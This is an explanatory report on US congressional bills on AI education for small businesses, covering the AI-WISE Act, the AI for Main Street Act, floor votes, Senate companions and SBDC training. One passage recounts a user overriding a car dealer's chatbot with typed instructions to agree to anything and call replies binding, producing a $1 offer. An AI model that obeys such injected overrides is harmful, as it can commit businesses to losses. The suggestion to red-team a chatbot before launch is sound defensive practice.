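- **Deciding what to adopt:** which tasks AI can do reliably, and whether a tool meets a need and is worth adopting

The list covers much of what is missing from the AI for Main Street Act, including how to decide that a tool is not worth having. According to its official title, the AI-WISE Act is meant to help small firms "critically evaluate" AI tools. In their speeches, its supporters put more weight on adoption. Scholten said it would give firms the knowledge "to embrace AI", and Williams praised it for backing material that would not focus only on risks.

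How to tell whether AI produced something may be the hardest of the ten topics to teach. Software for detecting AI-written text often makes mistakes, so the best advice for an owner may be to ask the supplier.

### The one-dollar Tahoe and the illegal advice

In the House debate on January 20, Velázquez gave two examples of what can go wrong when small firms rely on AI. According to the Congressional Record, she spoke of car dealers' chatbots offering pickup trucks for $1 and of "general purpose chatbots advising small businesses to break the law".

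The first example is the Watsonville case she had described at the markup, although the vehicle was not a pickup. Chris Bakke, a software entrepreneur, posted his exchange with the dealer's chatbot on X in December 2023. He had instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. The dealer did not honor the one-dollar offer that followed. Bakke was testing the chatbot for fun, but the exchange shows that a customer could override a sales tool's purpose just by typing instructions into it.

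Velázquez did not name the chatbot in her second example. It was probably MyCity, the New York chatbot she had written about in 2023, although MyCity was built for business questions rather than general use. In March 2024 the news site The Markup tested MyCity and found that it gave illegal advice. For example, it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, which New York City law generally forbids.

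The December 2023 letter had warned about this kind of error more than three months earlier. It had also praised MyCity for linking to pages written by people and for advising users to check its answers. Those precautions did not prevent the errors, and an owner who trusted the answer might never have followed the link.

The two cases put business owners at risk in different ways. In Watsonville, a customer manipulated the chatbot that the business provided for its customers. With MyCity, the chatbot gave wrong answers to business owners without anyone tricking it. An owner could face both problems and would need different precautions for each.

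### How the ten topics would help a shop owner

Suppose a bicycle shop owner is considering a chatbot for her website. She would do best to start at the end of the list, with what the tool would do and whether she needs it. If the shop gets 15 messages a day and each takes two minutes to answer, she spends half an hour a day on them, or 12.5 hours over a month of 25 working days. If most of the messages ask about opening hours, she could put the hours at the top of the homepage and might not need a chatbot. If many ask which tire fits which wheel, a chatbot could save her more time, but its mistakes would also be more serious.

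If she is still interested, she needs to know how the tool produces its answers. A chatbot built on a language model composes likely text, so it may state a return policy the shop has never had. She should also find out whether she already uses AI without knowing it, since her website's messaging service may be drafting replies with it. And she should keep up with changes to the product, because if the supplier replaces the underlying model in June, the answers she tested in March may no longer be a good guide.

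She should then check the supplier and its terms, including whether the company can use her customers' messages to train its models and who pays if the chatbot gives a wrong price. She should also settle how to update the shop's information, how to turn the chatbot off, and whom to call if it fails on a weekend.

The Watsonville case suggests a quick test for managing risk. Before customers see the chatbot, she and her employees could spend an hour trying to talk it into absurd discounts. If they succeed, she could stop it from discussing prices or choose another tool. Privacy needs a separate check, because customers will type in phone numbers and addresses, and some may type in card numbers. She should find out what the supplier stores and for how long, and collect as little as she can.

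Finally, she could let the chatbot answer routine questions but have an employee approve refunds and special orders. She should be just as careful when she asks a chatbot for advice. If it tells her that she may refuse cash, for example, she should check the city's rules before she puts up a sign.

A good module could take an owner through all this in about an hour. It could not test the chatbot or read the supplier's contract for her, and she would still need an adviser if she got stuck. The two House bills fit together mainly because the SBA would provide general lessons and the centers would help individual firms apply them.

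### Who would check the lessons

The Administrator would have to keep the material accurate and current "to the extent practicable", and to consult NIST and a new advisory working group about it. The bill does not require the SBA to follow their advice. It also places no duty on NIST and provides no money for NIST's work, so NIST's help would depend on how much staff time it could spare.

The Administrator would choose all the working group's members. At least four must be AI experts: one from the private sector, one from academia, one from an organization that knows how to make AI reliable, secure and protective of privacy, and one with experience creating teaching material about AI. The group must also include people who know how to reach small firms, with at least one from an SBA district office, one from a small business association and one from "each resource partner".

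That last phrase could mean one person for each type of partner or one for each partner organization. Under the first reading, the SBDCs, Women's Business Centers, SCORE and Veterans Business Outreach Centers would have one seat each, and the group would need about ten people. Under the second, each SBDC network and each Women's Business Center would need its own seat, which would make the group far too large to be useful. The SBA would almost certainly choose the smaller version.

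These numbers are minimums, so the Administrator could add as many people from AI companies as she liked. An AI company could also fill the seat for expertise in reliability and privacy, which might otherwise go to an independent group. The bill sets no conflict-of-interest rule or terms of office for members, and no meeting schedule.

The bill also exempts the group from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that covers most groups of outsiders who advise federal agencies. Under that law, an agency must file a charter before a committee meets and must balance the members' points of view. The agency must announce meetings in advance, open most of them to the public, keep minutes and make the committee's papers available. A federal official must attend, and a committee normally ends after two years unless the agency renews it.

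The exemption removes all these requirements. This would save time, which matters when the SBA has only 180 days to publish the material, and the group could meet at short notice when the technology changes. But the public would have no right to attend the meetings or read minutes of them. Reporters could still request SBA records under the Freedom of Information Act, but they would have to know what to ask for, and would probably get it long after the SBA had published the lessons. The list of required members restores some of the lost balance, but it doesn't open the group's work to the public. The SBA could easily do some of that by publishing the members' names, their employers and the group's recommendations.

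### Neutral lessons from companies that sell AI

The SBA's material could not favor one AI model or tool over similar ones, or one developer's products over another's. Companies that sell AI liked this rule. *Downing's AI-WISE Act Passes House* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Troy Downing, quotes letters of support from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Intuit, which makes the accounting software QuickBooks. OpenAI welcomed "model neutral" material, and Intuit also praised its neutrality. The rule keeps government lessons from recommending a competitor's products, and all of these companies stand to gain if more small firms use AI.

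The rule also benefits owners, since the SBA should not steer them to a product because its maker has good connections in Washington. But it limits how useful the lessons can be. An owner who has learned to compare chatbots may want to know which ones did well in a test. The SBA could probably publish facts about several products, such as their prices or how long they store data, but a ranking would be hard to reconcile with the rule. It is also unclear whether the SBA could warn owners about a serious security flaw in one product, although a factual warning is not the same as a preference for its rivals. Because the rule covers any "group of entities", a strict reading could stop the SBA from recommending American models over Chinese ones.

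The bill also lets the SBA use outside material in its lessons. The Administrator must consider what resource partners have already developed and may consider what private entities have developed. Borrowing makes sense for an agency that has 180 days and no new money, but much of the free training on AI comes from companies that sell it and shows their own products. Company material could also reach the SBA through the centers, since Google backs the SBDC network's training program.

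The neutrality rule would still apply to anything that the SBA borrowed, so an editor would have to remove product names, replace screenshots or add examples from competitors. Subtler preferences are harder to remove. A lesson could name no products but describe a feature as essential when only one company offers it, or treat every company fairly but assume that the owner ought to buy something. The required topic on whether a tool is "worth adopting" is the best protection against that assumption, provided that someone without a product to sell writes that part. The bill does not require the SBA to disclose where its material came from, though a line at the top of each lesson would be enough.

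The rule covers only the SBA's own lessons. Resource partners may develop specialized or local versions that include examples of AI tools common in their communities, and the bill does not require those versions to be neutral. A center in an orchard district could therefore recommend a particular program for forecasting the harvest. That might help growers more than a neutral lesson would, but they would rely more on the center's judgment and its independence from sponsors.

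The AI-WISE Act is stricter about favoritism between companies than a separate bill that would have NIST write "technology-neutral" guidance for small firms. In the House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 3679, the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*, "technology-neutral" means that firms should be able to follow the guidance with readily available technology that suits them.

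### Whether the SBA would meet the deadline

The 180-day deadline makes the AI-WISE Act more demanding on paper than the AI for Main Street Act, which has none. Congress could easily check compliance by seeing whether the lessons were online. But the bill has no penalty for missing the deadline, and it does not require the SBA to tell Congress how many owners use the lessons or whether they learn anything from them.

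After the AI-WISE Act, the House Committee on Small Business took up a bill the same day that gave reason for concern about whether the SBA carries out the laws Congress passes. The bill would make the SBA start a program promoting employee ownership. Its sponsor, LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, said that Congress had required the program six years earlier and the SBA had yet to implement it. Williams, a Republican, agreed that the SBA should "finally" carry out the law. Velázquez had opened the meeting by complaining that the agency ignored the committee's letters and requests for meetings.

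Publishing online lessons is a smaller job than running a new program, and the SBA could borrow much of the content. Keeping the lessons current would be harder, because the agency's staff would have to update them indefinitely alongside their other duties.

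## The House votes of January 20, 2026

The House took up both AI bills on the afternoon of Tuesday, January 20, 2026. They were two of five small-business bills the House passed that day, all from the Committee on Small Business's November markup. Leaders brought up all five under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for bills they expect to pass easily.

### How suspension of the rules works

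A member moves to suspend the rules and pass a bill, and the House decides both questions in one vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2025), debate lasts at most 40 minutes, and members can't offer amendments from the floor or raise procedural objections to the bill. This speeds up passage, but two-thirds of the members voting must agree, instead of the usual simple majority. The Speaker decides which bills to handle this way, usually after committee leaders from both parties have recommended them. If the motion fails, the House can take up the bill again.

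The motion can include changes a committee has already made. That is how the AI for Main Street Act passed "as amended", with its title corrected, even though members could not amend it on the floor.

The main alternative to suspension is a special rule, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate for one bill. Leaders use special rules mostly for complex or disputed bills, and each rule itself takes up floor time. In the 2023–24 Congress, the House considered 681 of 1,032 measures (66 percent) under suspension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025). Every Small Business Committee measure that reached the floor in those two years did so under suspension, so this was the usual procedure for bills from the committee that handled the AI bills.

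Scholten, a Democrat in a Republican-majority House, had few ways to get a vote on the AI-WISE Act other than suspension of the rules. In 2023–24, 87 percent of the minority-party measures that reached the floor came up under suspension, and none under a special rule.

### The five small-business bills

The other three bills were about SBA loans. Two concerned the 504 program, which helps small firms buy land, buildings and heavy machinery.

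| Bill | What it would do | How it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Mariana Islands Small Business Access Act (H.R. 3496) | Open the SBA's program of loans up to $50,000 to firms in the islands | Voice vote |
| Main Street Parity Act (H.R. 5763) | Lower the minimum down payment on 504 loans for properties such as car washes and bowling alleys to 10 percent | 383–8 |
| AI for Main Street Act (H.R. 5764) | Require SBDCs to help firms evaluate and use AI | 395–14 |
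| 504 Program Risk Oversight Act (H.R. 5788) | Require the SBA to report to Congress every year on the risk in its 504 loans | Voice vote |
| AI-WISE Act (H.R. 5784) | Require the SBA to publish teaching material on AI | Voice vote |

The House also passed two veterans' bills under suspension that day, both by voice vote, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026). The SBA hotline bill was not on the suspension list. The Committee on Small Business had approved it 18–9 in November, exactly the two-thirds share a bill needs to pass the House under suspension, so it would have been a riskier choice.

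### The case for the two AI bills

Members had 40 minutes to debate each AI bill, but judging by the time marks in the Congressional Record, each debate took about 10 minutes at most. Debate on suspension bills in 2023–24 averaged 12 minutes.

Williams, the committee's chairman, opened the debate on the AI for Main Street Act. He argued that many small firms can't adopt AI because they lack the staff, expertise or capital. The bill could supply only the expertise. He said it would give centers a "core duty" to help entrepreneurs. In the Congressional Record, he describes that duty as assisting them "in fighting AI in their businesses", presumably a slip or a transcription error.

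Alford began with the fear that AI will put business owners and workers out of business. He said his bill was designed "to make sure that does not happen". An advice program might help a firm keep up with a competitor, but it can't protect the firm from changes in its whole industry. Alford also said the bill would make AI support "consistent, accessible, and nationwide", including in rural towns and farming communities like those in his district. The bill would give every center the same duty but sets no minimum level of service, so the help might not be consistent.

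He stressed that owners should learn to use AI "securely, safely, ethically, and effectively". The bill's text covers security but doesn't mention ethics. Velázquez also supported the bill and warned that AI could have "disastrous consequences" if firms used it incorrectly.

She said much more about the dangers about 20 minutes later, in the debate on the AI-WISE Act. According to the Congressional Record, she told the House that AI's output is prone to bias, discrimination, misinformation and omissions, and that security flaws can leave firms that use it open to attack. Because nobody can predict how AI will develop, she said, new risks could appear as it gains abilities. She warned that a small firm using a flawed model could therefore damage its reputation or get into legal trouble, and gave as examples the car dealers' chatbots and the chatbots that advised businesses to break the law.

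Velázquez attributed many such incidents to AI's "current technological immaturity". If she is right, better models will prevent some of them, and lessons about today's errors will soon be out of date. But some risks, such as employees sharing customers' records with a chatbot, don't depend on the quality of the model.

Williams made a more practical case for the AI-WISE Act. He said that large corporations can afford consultants and failed experiments, but that for a small business owner like himself "every dollar matters". He said the bill would help owners judge a tool's limits and whether it is worth the cost before they pay for it, which is close to what the text requires. He also praised the bill for authorizing no new spending and for keeping the government focused on "information, not mandates". Neither AI bill would require a business to do anything, but the AI for Main Street Act,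 which he had just asked the House to pass, would impose a mandate on the centers.

Downing argued that firms with steady access to capital are better placed to adopt new technology and deal with its effects. He said small firms, including those in his rural Montana district, often lack both the money and the information. The AI-WISE Act would help only with the information.

### No speaker in opposition

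Three members spoke on each bill, all in support. House rules reserve half the debate, 20 minutes on each bill, for the opposition. Because Velázquez, the minority's senior committee member, supported both bills, an opponent could have claimed that time, but nobody did.

This is normal for suspension bills. The Congressional Research Service found only three measures in 2023–24, apart from spending bills, on which a member who actually opposed the measure claimed the time. As a result, the debates contain no argument against either bill. As at the November markup, nobody asked how centers would pay for the extra work or staff it.

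### Why only one AI bill got a recorded vote

The House passed the AI-WISE Act by voice vote, which produces no count and no list of names. In a voice vote, the chair asks members to call out "aye" or "no" at the end of debate and judges by ear which side has won. The chair found that two-thirds were in favor of the bill, and nobody objected. Two-thirds of suspension motions in 2023–24 ended the same way.

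The chair also judged that the AI for Main Street Act had the two-thirds it needed. Williams then demanded the yeas and nays, a vote in which the House records how each member voted. Such a demand succeeds if one-fifth of the members present support it. The chair had announced at 3:30 p.m. that she would postpone any recorded votes on suspension bills, so members voted on the bill that evening.

Williams was in charge of the bill on the floor and had just won the voice vote, so his demand for a recorded vote was not a sign of opposition. He also demanded one on the Main Street Parity Act, which he had written, and gave no reason in either case. Members sometimes demand recorded votes to slow the House down, but a committee chairman from the majority party had little reason to delay his own bills. The Progressive Caucus Center's *Suspensions in the 2nd Session of the 117th Congress* describes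 some members using the tactic in 2021–22.

A more likely motive is that a recorded vote gives supporters a number to advertise, and the AI-WISE Act had no vote count. Fox News reported Alford's success that evening under the headline *House passes AI education bill for small businesses in landslide 395-14 vote* (Briceno, 2026).

Williams forced a recorded vote on another small-business bill in June 2026, and it passed 415–0 with one member voting "present", according to the bill tracker LegiList (2026). A recorded vote can therefore take place even when nobody opposes a bill. Since a voice vote does not prove that everyone agrees, some of the members who voted against the AI for Main Street Act may also have disliked the AI-WISE Act, but the House has no record of their opposition.

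### Roll call 33

The House returned at 6:30 p.m. and voted first on the Main Street Parity Act. That vote closed at 6:54. The vote on the AI for Main Street Act, roll call 33, closed at 7:05 with 395 in favor, 14 against, and 22 not voting. Republicans voted 196–11 and Democrats 199–3, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 20, 2026* (2026).

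The two-thirds requirement applies only to members who vote. Two-thirds of the 409 votes cast is 272.67, so the bill needed 273 votes and received 122 more than that.

Scholten, who co-led the AI for Main Street Act and sponsored the AI-WISE Act, was absent. In a statement printed after the vote, she said she had been unable to vote that day and would have voted yes.

The 14 opponents can be grouped by how they voted on the Main Street Parity Act a few minutes earlier. Their names come from the Congressional Record, and their parties and states come from *House vote house-119-2-33* (2026) by the vote tracker OurCongress.

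- **Against both bills:** Republicans Warren Davidson (Ohio), Pat Harrigan and Brad Knott (both North Carolina) and Keith Self (Texas), and Democrat Lizzie Fletcher (Texas)
- **For the Main Street Parity Act but against the AI for Main Street Act:** Republicans Andrew Clyde and Mike Collins (both Georgia), Russell Fry (South Carolina), Thomas Massie (Kentucky), John McGuire (Virginia), Scott Perry (Pennsylvania) and Chip Roy (Texas), and Democrat Rashida Tlaib (Michigan)
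- **Absent for the Main Street Parity Act, against the AI for Main Street Act:** Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (New York)

None of the 14 spoke in the debate or added an explanation to the Record after the vote, and Briceno's article quotes none of them. No public statement of reasons has turned up from Ocasio-Cortez, Massie or Roy. The other 11 may have given their reasons in a newsletter or local interview.

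Their votes are only weak evidence of their reasons. The eight who had just supported another small-business bill, the Main Street Parity Act, probably objected to something specific in the AI for Main Street Act. The five who opposed both bills may have had a broader objection unrelated to AI. Members could also have opposed the AI bill for contradictory reasons. One might think the government shouldn't promote AI to businesses, and another that it shouldn't give centers a new duty without paying for it.

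The AI for Main Street Act got 12 more votes than the Main Street Parity Act, but a smaller share of those voting supported it (96.6 percent, compared with 98 percent). The higher total came from 18 members who missed the earlier vote but arrived in time for roll call 33, where 17 of them voted yes. Five of the 18 said they would also have supported the Main Street Parity Act. Three members who had opposed that bill voted for the AI for Main Street Act: Republicans Josh Brecheen and Victoria Spartz, and Democrat Sharice Davids.

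### Agreement and priority

Roll call 33 is good evidence that members of both parties found the AI for Main Street Act acceptable. Nearly 97 percent of those voting supported it, and none of its opponents argued against it in the House. Passage under suspension of the rules requires a two-thirds vote, so the bill could not have passed with Republican votes alone.

A large margin is less impressive for a suspension bill than for a bill chosen at random, because leaders pick bills for suspension that they expect to pass. In 2023–24, the House approved 536 of the 545 House bills it first considered under suspension.

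The vote also shows little about how much members wanted the bill, because the bill authorized no new money and nobody had to cut another program or justify a higher budget. A vote on an amendment moving, say, $10 million from another SBA program to AI advisers, or about $159,000 for each of the 63 networks, would have shown how many of the 395 supporters wanted the new duty enough to fund it. Members could not offer such an amendment under suspension.

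House leaders used suspension for several major spending bills in 2023–24, so its use does not in itself mean that they considered the bill minor. Unlike the two AI bills, however, those spending bills committed large sums and drew substantial opposition.

Floor time is another sign of priority, and the AI bills needed very little of it. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House left Washington in September 2026 until after the November elections, even as calls for Congress to act on AI grew. The early departure was not a judgment on the two small-business bills, because they had already gone to the Senate. Still, the House did not stay in session to work on other AI legislation, despite broad agreement on advice for small firms.

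Broad support in the House doesn't guarantee action in the Senate. Of the 545 House bills first considered under suspension in 2023–24, the Senate passed 172, or 32 percent, and the president signed all of those. Different parties controlled the two chambers in those years, but Republicans held both in 2026, so the rate may not apply.

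## The Senate companion and later bills, January to December 2026

The Senate received both House bills on January 26, 2026, and referred them to its Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship. The committee already had a near-copy of one of them, the AI for Mainstreet Act (S. 3586), which Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) had introduced on January 7. Both senators serve on the committee, according to FedScoop's *Senate bill seeks more AI support for SBA development centers*.

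### S. 3586 and its supporters

S. 3586, the companion to the AI for Main Street Act, would give SBDCs the same duty as the House bill, in the same words and with the same definition of AI. It differs only in keeping the old spelling "Mainstreet", which the House committee had corrected in November, and in the wording of its funding limit, which rules out additional amounts for "this Act or the amendments made by this Act". The House clause mentions only the Act, but the effect should be the same. House Republican leaders' guidelines for scheduling bills explain the House clause. Those guidelines don't bind the Senate, so Young and Cantwell didn't need the limit to get a vote, but they kept it.

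Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, joined the Senate companion bill, S. 3586, on March 25. That gave it two supporters from each party. In *Husted joins bill to help small businesses utilize AI* (Office of Senator Jon Husted, 2026), Husted argued that the United States must lead in AI to achieve "national security and economic dominance". Young and Cantwell had made the more modest argument that small firms need help to keep up.

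Three outside groups endorsed the bill within two days of its introduction, and two of them have a clear commercial reason to want more small firms using AI. Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, including AI "agents" that carry out tasks with little supervision, and could gain customers among firms that learn about AI at their local centers. Its head of federal affairs, Hugh Gamble, said that such agents can already help small businesses and that training would help more of them "adopt AI responsibly" (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Introduce Bill to Help Small Businesses Succeed in Digital Economy*, 2026).

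The second is the Connected Commerce Council, or 3C, which speaks for small firms that rely on digital tools. CNBC reported in 2022 that Google and Amazon, which both sell AI services, fund the group. 3C (2026) praised the bill for using "trusted SBDCs" and urged the Senate to advance it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the third endorser, is an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards and does not sell AI products. Its president, Brad Carson, said the bill would help entrepreneurs outside technology hubs, and his statement did not mention risks.

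A firm can profit from training that also helps its customers, so company support doesn't make the bill a bad idea. But S. 3586, like the House version, has no rule against favoring particular vendors, so a center could teach with material supplied by one of these companies.

The AI-WISE Act appears to have no Senate companion. The Senate can still pass the House bill, but no senator has publicly taken the lead on it.

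### Where the bills stand

Neither House bill had moved in the Senate by June 2026. The last action on H.R. 5764, the House bill for the centers, was its referral on January 26. PolicySoup's *H.R. 5764 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists only one committee meeting on it, the House markup of November 2025. Congress.wiki also dates the last progress on the AI-WISE Act to January 26. S. 3586 gained its two cosponsors in March but had no committee vote.

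By December 6, 2026, no evidence had turned up that Congress had taken further action on any of the three bills or added them to a defense or spending bill. All three were probably still in committee.

Members also introduced or advanced several related bills during 2026:

| Bill | Lead sponsor | What it would do | Last recorded step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5764, AI for Main Street Act | Alford (R) | Require SBDCs to help firms evaluate and use AI | Referred to the Senate small-business committee, January 26 |
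| S. 3586, AI for Mainstreet Act | Young (R) | The same | Referred to the same committee, January 7 |
| H.R. 5784, AI-WISE Act | Scholten (D) | Require the SBA to publish teaching material on AI | Referred to the same committee, January 26 |
| S. 3888, Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act | Moran (R) | Require the Commerce Department to develop AI training | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, February 12 |
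| H.R. 3679, Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act | Collins (R) | Require NIST to develop AI resources for small firms | Passed the House on February 23, then referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 8881, SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act | Finstad (R) | Require the SBA to report on its own use of AI | Passed the House, June 23 |

### How they could still pass

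A Senate committee normally votes on a bill and reports it to the full chamber, which puts it on a calendar. Most minor bills then pass by unanimous consent. Party leaders ask all senators in advance whether they object, and if nobody does, the Senate passes the bill without a recorded vote.

A bill can wait in the Senate for months and then pass quickly. One bill in LegiList went to the Senate small-business committee on March 27, 2025, and the committee approved it that July. The bill then waited nine months on the calendar before the Senate replaced the committee's version and passed it by unanimous consent on April 29, 2026. The process took 13 months, and the House bills have had a little over ten.

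Senators can save time by unanimously agreeing to take a bill from a committee that hasn't voted on it, but a single objection blocks unanimous consent at any stage. The 14 House members who voted against the AI for Main Street Act could not stop it, but one senator with the same objections could block its passage by unanimous consent. Supporters would then need floor time, which Senate leaders rarely give to a bill this small, and usually 60 votes to end debate.

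Which bill the Senate passes also matters this late in the year. H.R. 5764 would go straight to the president if the Senate passed it without changes, while S. 3586 would still need a House vote, even though the two texts are almost identical.

The remaining route is to include the bill in a larger one that Congress is likely to pass anyway, such as the annual defense bill or a spending package, which often carry unrelated provisions. Congress enacted the definition of AI that the AI for Main Street Act uses as part of the defense act for fiscal 2021. It also used the defense act of August 2018 to require SBDCs to help with succession planning.

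The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill on July 22, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Congress was still considering additions to the bill on December 3, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The small-business provisions would be easy to add because they are short, authorize no money and have support from both parties. But negotiators have many requests for additions, and no one appears to have publicly asked them to include these provisions.

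### What happens on January 3, 2027

This Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. Sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee and a House vote again. The 395–14 vote would have no legal force, although supporters could cite it to argue for quick action.

For the centers and the SBA, nothing would change on that date, since neither needs an order from Congress to teach AI.

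Cantwell and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, introduced an earlier bill on AI training, S. 4487, on June 11, 2024, according to ProPublica's *S.4487*. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell then chaired, approved the bill, but the full Senate never took it up, as FedScoop reported. It died when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the two senators waited more than a year to introduce a new version.

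### The Commerce Department's training bill

Moran and Cantwell introduced the new version, S. 3888, on February 12, 2026. Moran, whose party now has the majority, is the lead sponsor this time. The bill was still in committee as of August 3, according to Steptoe. LegiPlex's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2026* lists no House companion.

The U.S. Senate's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to develop AI training for small firms. The Secretary would work through NIST and the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program whose centers advise smaller manufacturers. The Secretary would have to consult the SBA, the Agriculture Department and people from private companies. The training would have to serve rural, tribal and underserved communities and advanced manufacturers.

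The required subjects are mostly ordinary business tasks: getting credit, accounting, planning, cybersecurity, marketing, managing suppliers, government contracting and exporting. The training must also cover "prompt engineering", or writing effective instructions for an AI model. The Secretary could add other new technologies. The bill's example is "quantum-hybrid computing", which combines quantum and conventional computers and might eventually be useful to an advanced manufacturer, though not to a bakery.

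The SBA would help distribute the material through its resource partners, including SBDCs, Women's Business Centers and SCORE. The bill also names the Apex Accelerators, a Defense Department program that helps firms win government contracts.

Moran and Cantwell changed several parts of the U.S. Senate's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training and Toolkit Act of 2024* (2024), the version they first introduced:

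| | 2024 bill as introduced | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Training resources and toolkits | Training resources |
| Reviews | At least every two years | Within 18 months, then at least yearly |
| Grants to trainers | Allowed | Allowed, in coordination with the SBA |
| Private gifts to pay for grants | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Reports to Congress | After one year, by year three, then every two years | After one year, by year two, then yearly |
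| End date | None | Three years after enactment |

When Cantwell and Moran introduced the 2026 bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's press release listed three provisions that are not in the text the committee posted: private gifts, updates at least every two years, and a rule that at least 25 percent of grant money go to small businesses in rural or underserved areas. The gifts and the two-year updates match the 2024 version, so the release may partly describe an old draft. The release and the bill's official title also still mention "toolkits," but the 2026 text requires only training resources.

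The most important of these differences concerns gifts. The 2024 bill did not limit who could give, so companies that sell AI could have paid for lessons on how to use it. Without gifts, the Commerce Department would have less reason to please donors, but also less money. The 2026 bill permits grants but authorizes no money for them, so the department might make none unless Congress appropriated money or the department found it in its existing budget.

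The new end date shortens the program. The Secretary has a year to produce the training, which leaves only two years in which anyone must maintain it. The second yearly report would be due the day the law expired. The training could stay online after that, but nobody would have to correct it when the technology changed.

### How its design differs from the House bills

S. 3888 and the AI-WISE Act would both have a federal agency write lessons for the SBA's partners to pass on. The AI-WISE Act puts the SBA in charge and has it consult NIST, while S. 3888 puts the Commerce Department in charge and has it consult the SBA. NIST knows more about AI, and the SBA has more contact with small firms, so either arrangement could work if the two agencies cooperated. Passing both bills would make less sense, because two agencies would write overlapping lessons for the same centers and neither bill requires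 them to divide the work.

S. 3888 starts from tasks that owners already have, including the bookkeeping and marketing that Scholten mentioned at the House markup. Unlike the AI-WISE Act, it does not require lessons on protecting customers' privacy, reading a supplier's terms or deciding that a tool isn't worth having, and it has no rule against favoring one company's products. An owner who took only the Commerce Department's course might learn to use AI for invoices but not when to distrust it.

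The yearly reports under S. 3888 must give the number and type of firms using the training and the training's effect on their revenue, sales and workforce. Neither House bill requires similar data. The effect would be hard to establish, because firms whose owners sign up for training might have grown anyway, and the bill does not require a comparison with other firms.

It is also the only one of the three that could bring centers new money. Its grants may go to "persons providing training", which could include SBDCs. Unlike the AI for Main Street Act, it would not require them to teach anything.

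Mike Collins of Georgia, one of the 14 who opposed the AI for Main Street Act, sponsored another bill on the subject, H.R. 3679, which would have NIST develop AI resources for small businesses. The House passed it on February 23, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*. Collins evidently accepts that the government can give small firms guidance on AI. He may have objected to giving the centers another duty, but his vote and his bill don't prove it.

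### The SBA's own use of AI

Representatives Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, and George Latimer, a New York Democrat, introduced H.R. 8881, a bill on the SBA's own use of AI, on May 19, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026*, 2026). The House passed it by voice vote under suspension of the rules on June 23, five weeks after its introduction, whereas the AI for Main Street Act had taken more than three months.

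The bill would require the SBA to send its first report to the House and Senate small-business committees within 90 days and another every year after that. Each report would cover how the agency uses AI and machine learning, the benefits and risks of doing so, and how the agency can manage them. SBA officials would have to brief the committees within 30 days of each report.

Much of the list repeats the AI-WISE Act. The SBA would have to explain how it can keep people involved in important decisions, which tasks AI can do reliably, and whether a tool meets a need and is worth adopting. If both bills became law, the agency would teach owners to ask several of these questions and would also have to answer them for itself. Its answers could serve as examples in the lessons, but H.R. 8881 does not require the SBA to publish them.

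The SBA would also have to describe how it *can* keep people involved, but not show that it does. The reports would cover only the agency and not, for example, an SBDC that used a chatbot to answer clients' questions.

According to the Congressional Record (2026), Williams told the House that AI could help the SBA detect fraud and improper payments and improve customer service. If a fraud detection system wrongly flagged a loan application, an honest owner might wait weeks for money unless an employee checked the decision.

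Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, cited New York City's chatbot for business owners in support of the bill. He recalled the letter warning about the chatbot and attributed it to the committee, although eight of the committee's Democrats had sent it. He said the city's mayor had since closed the chatbot to save money and had called it "unusable".

As in January, all the speakers were in favor. On August 3, Steptoe listed H.R. 8881 as having passed only the House, and no Senate vote had been found by December 6. Scholten's related bill, H.R. 8664, would make the SBA carry out recommendations from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on AI in small-business contracting and research programs. It had not passed the House as of August.

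## AI training at the centers and the money for it, 2024 to 2026

Small firms can get free AI training without waiting for Congress. The SBDC network has offered some since 2024 with Google's backing, and Google also funds courses for business owners through the US Chamber of Commerce. Congress raised the centers' own funding for fiscal 2026, but the SBA paid some centers late, and the president has proposed no funding for any of them in fiscal 2027.

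### AI U and Google's $10 million

Google announced AI U on September 12, 2024, at the SBDCs' annual conference in Atlanta. Its charitable arm, Google.org, pledged $10 million to America's SBDC, the association that represents the centers. In *New initiatives to help small businesses grow with AI* (2024), Lisa Gevelber, founder of Google's training program Grow with Google, said the money would support training for business owners and "AI Clinics" at centers on university and community college campuses. Advisers would train students, who would help local firms use AI. The clinics would be free, according to the University of North Dakota's *Google announces $10M grant to America's Small Business Development Centers* (2024).

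Much of the program is for the advisers themselves. Google gave the network more than 500 scholarships to its online course AI Essentials, according to innovationIOWA's *America's SBDCs receive $10 million to connect small businesses with AI* (2024). A committee that included nine AI experts worked on the first curriculum, "Grow Your Business with AI-Powered Tools by Google". It trained 180 SBDC staff at the Atlanta conference, according to Albany CEO's *UGA SBDC to Operationalize Portion of $10M Google Grant* (2024).

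The current lessons for advisers have less of Google in them. In March 2026 the association released five updated online modules, which a committee of SBDC staff had developed. America's SBDC's *Why AI Training is the New Competitive Standard for Small Business* (2026) lists their subjects:

- AI basics, including data privacy
- marketing and sales
- finance, including bookkeeping and projections
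- business operations
- AI agents

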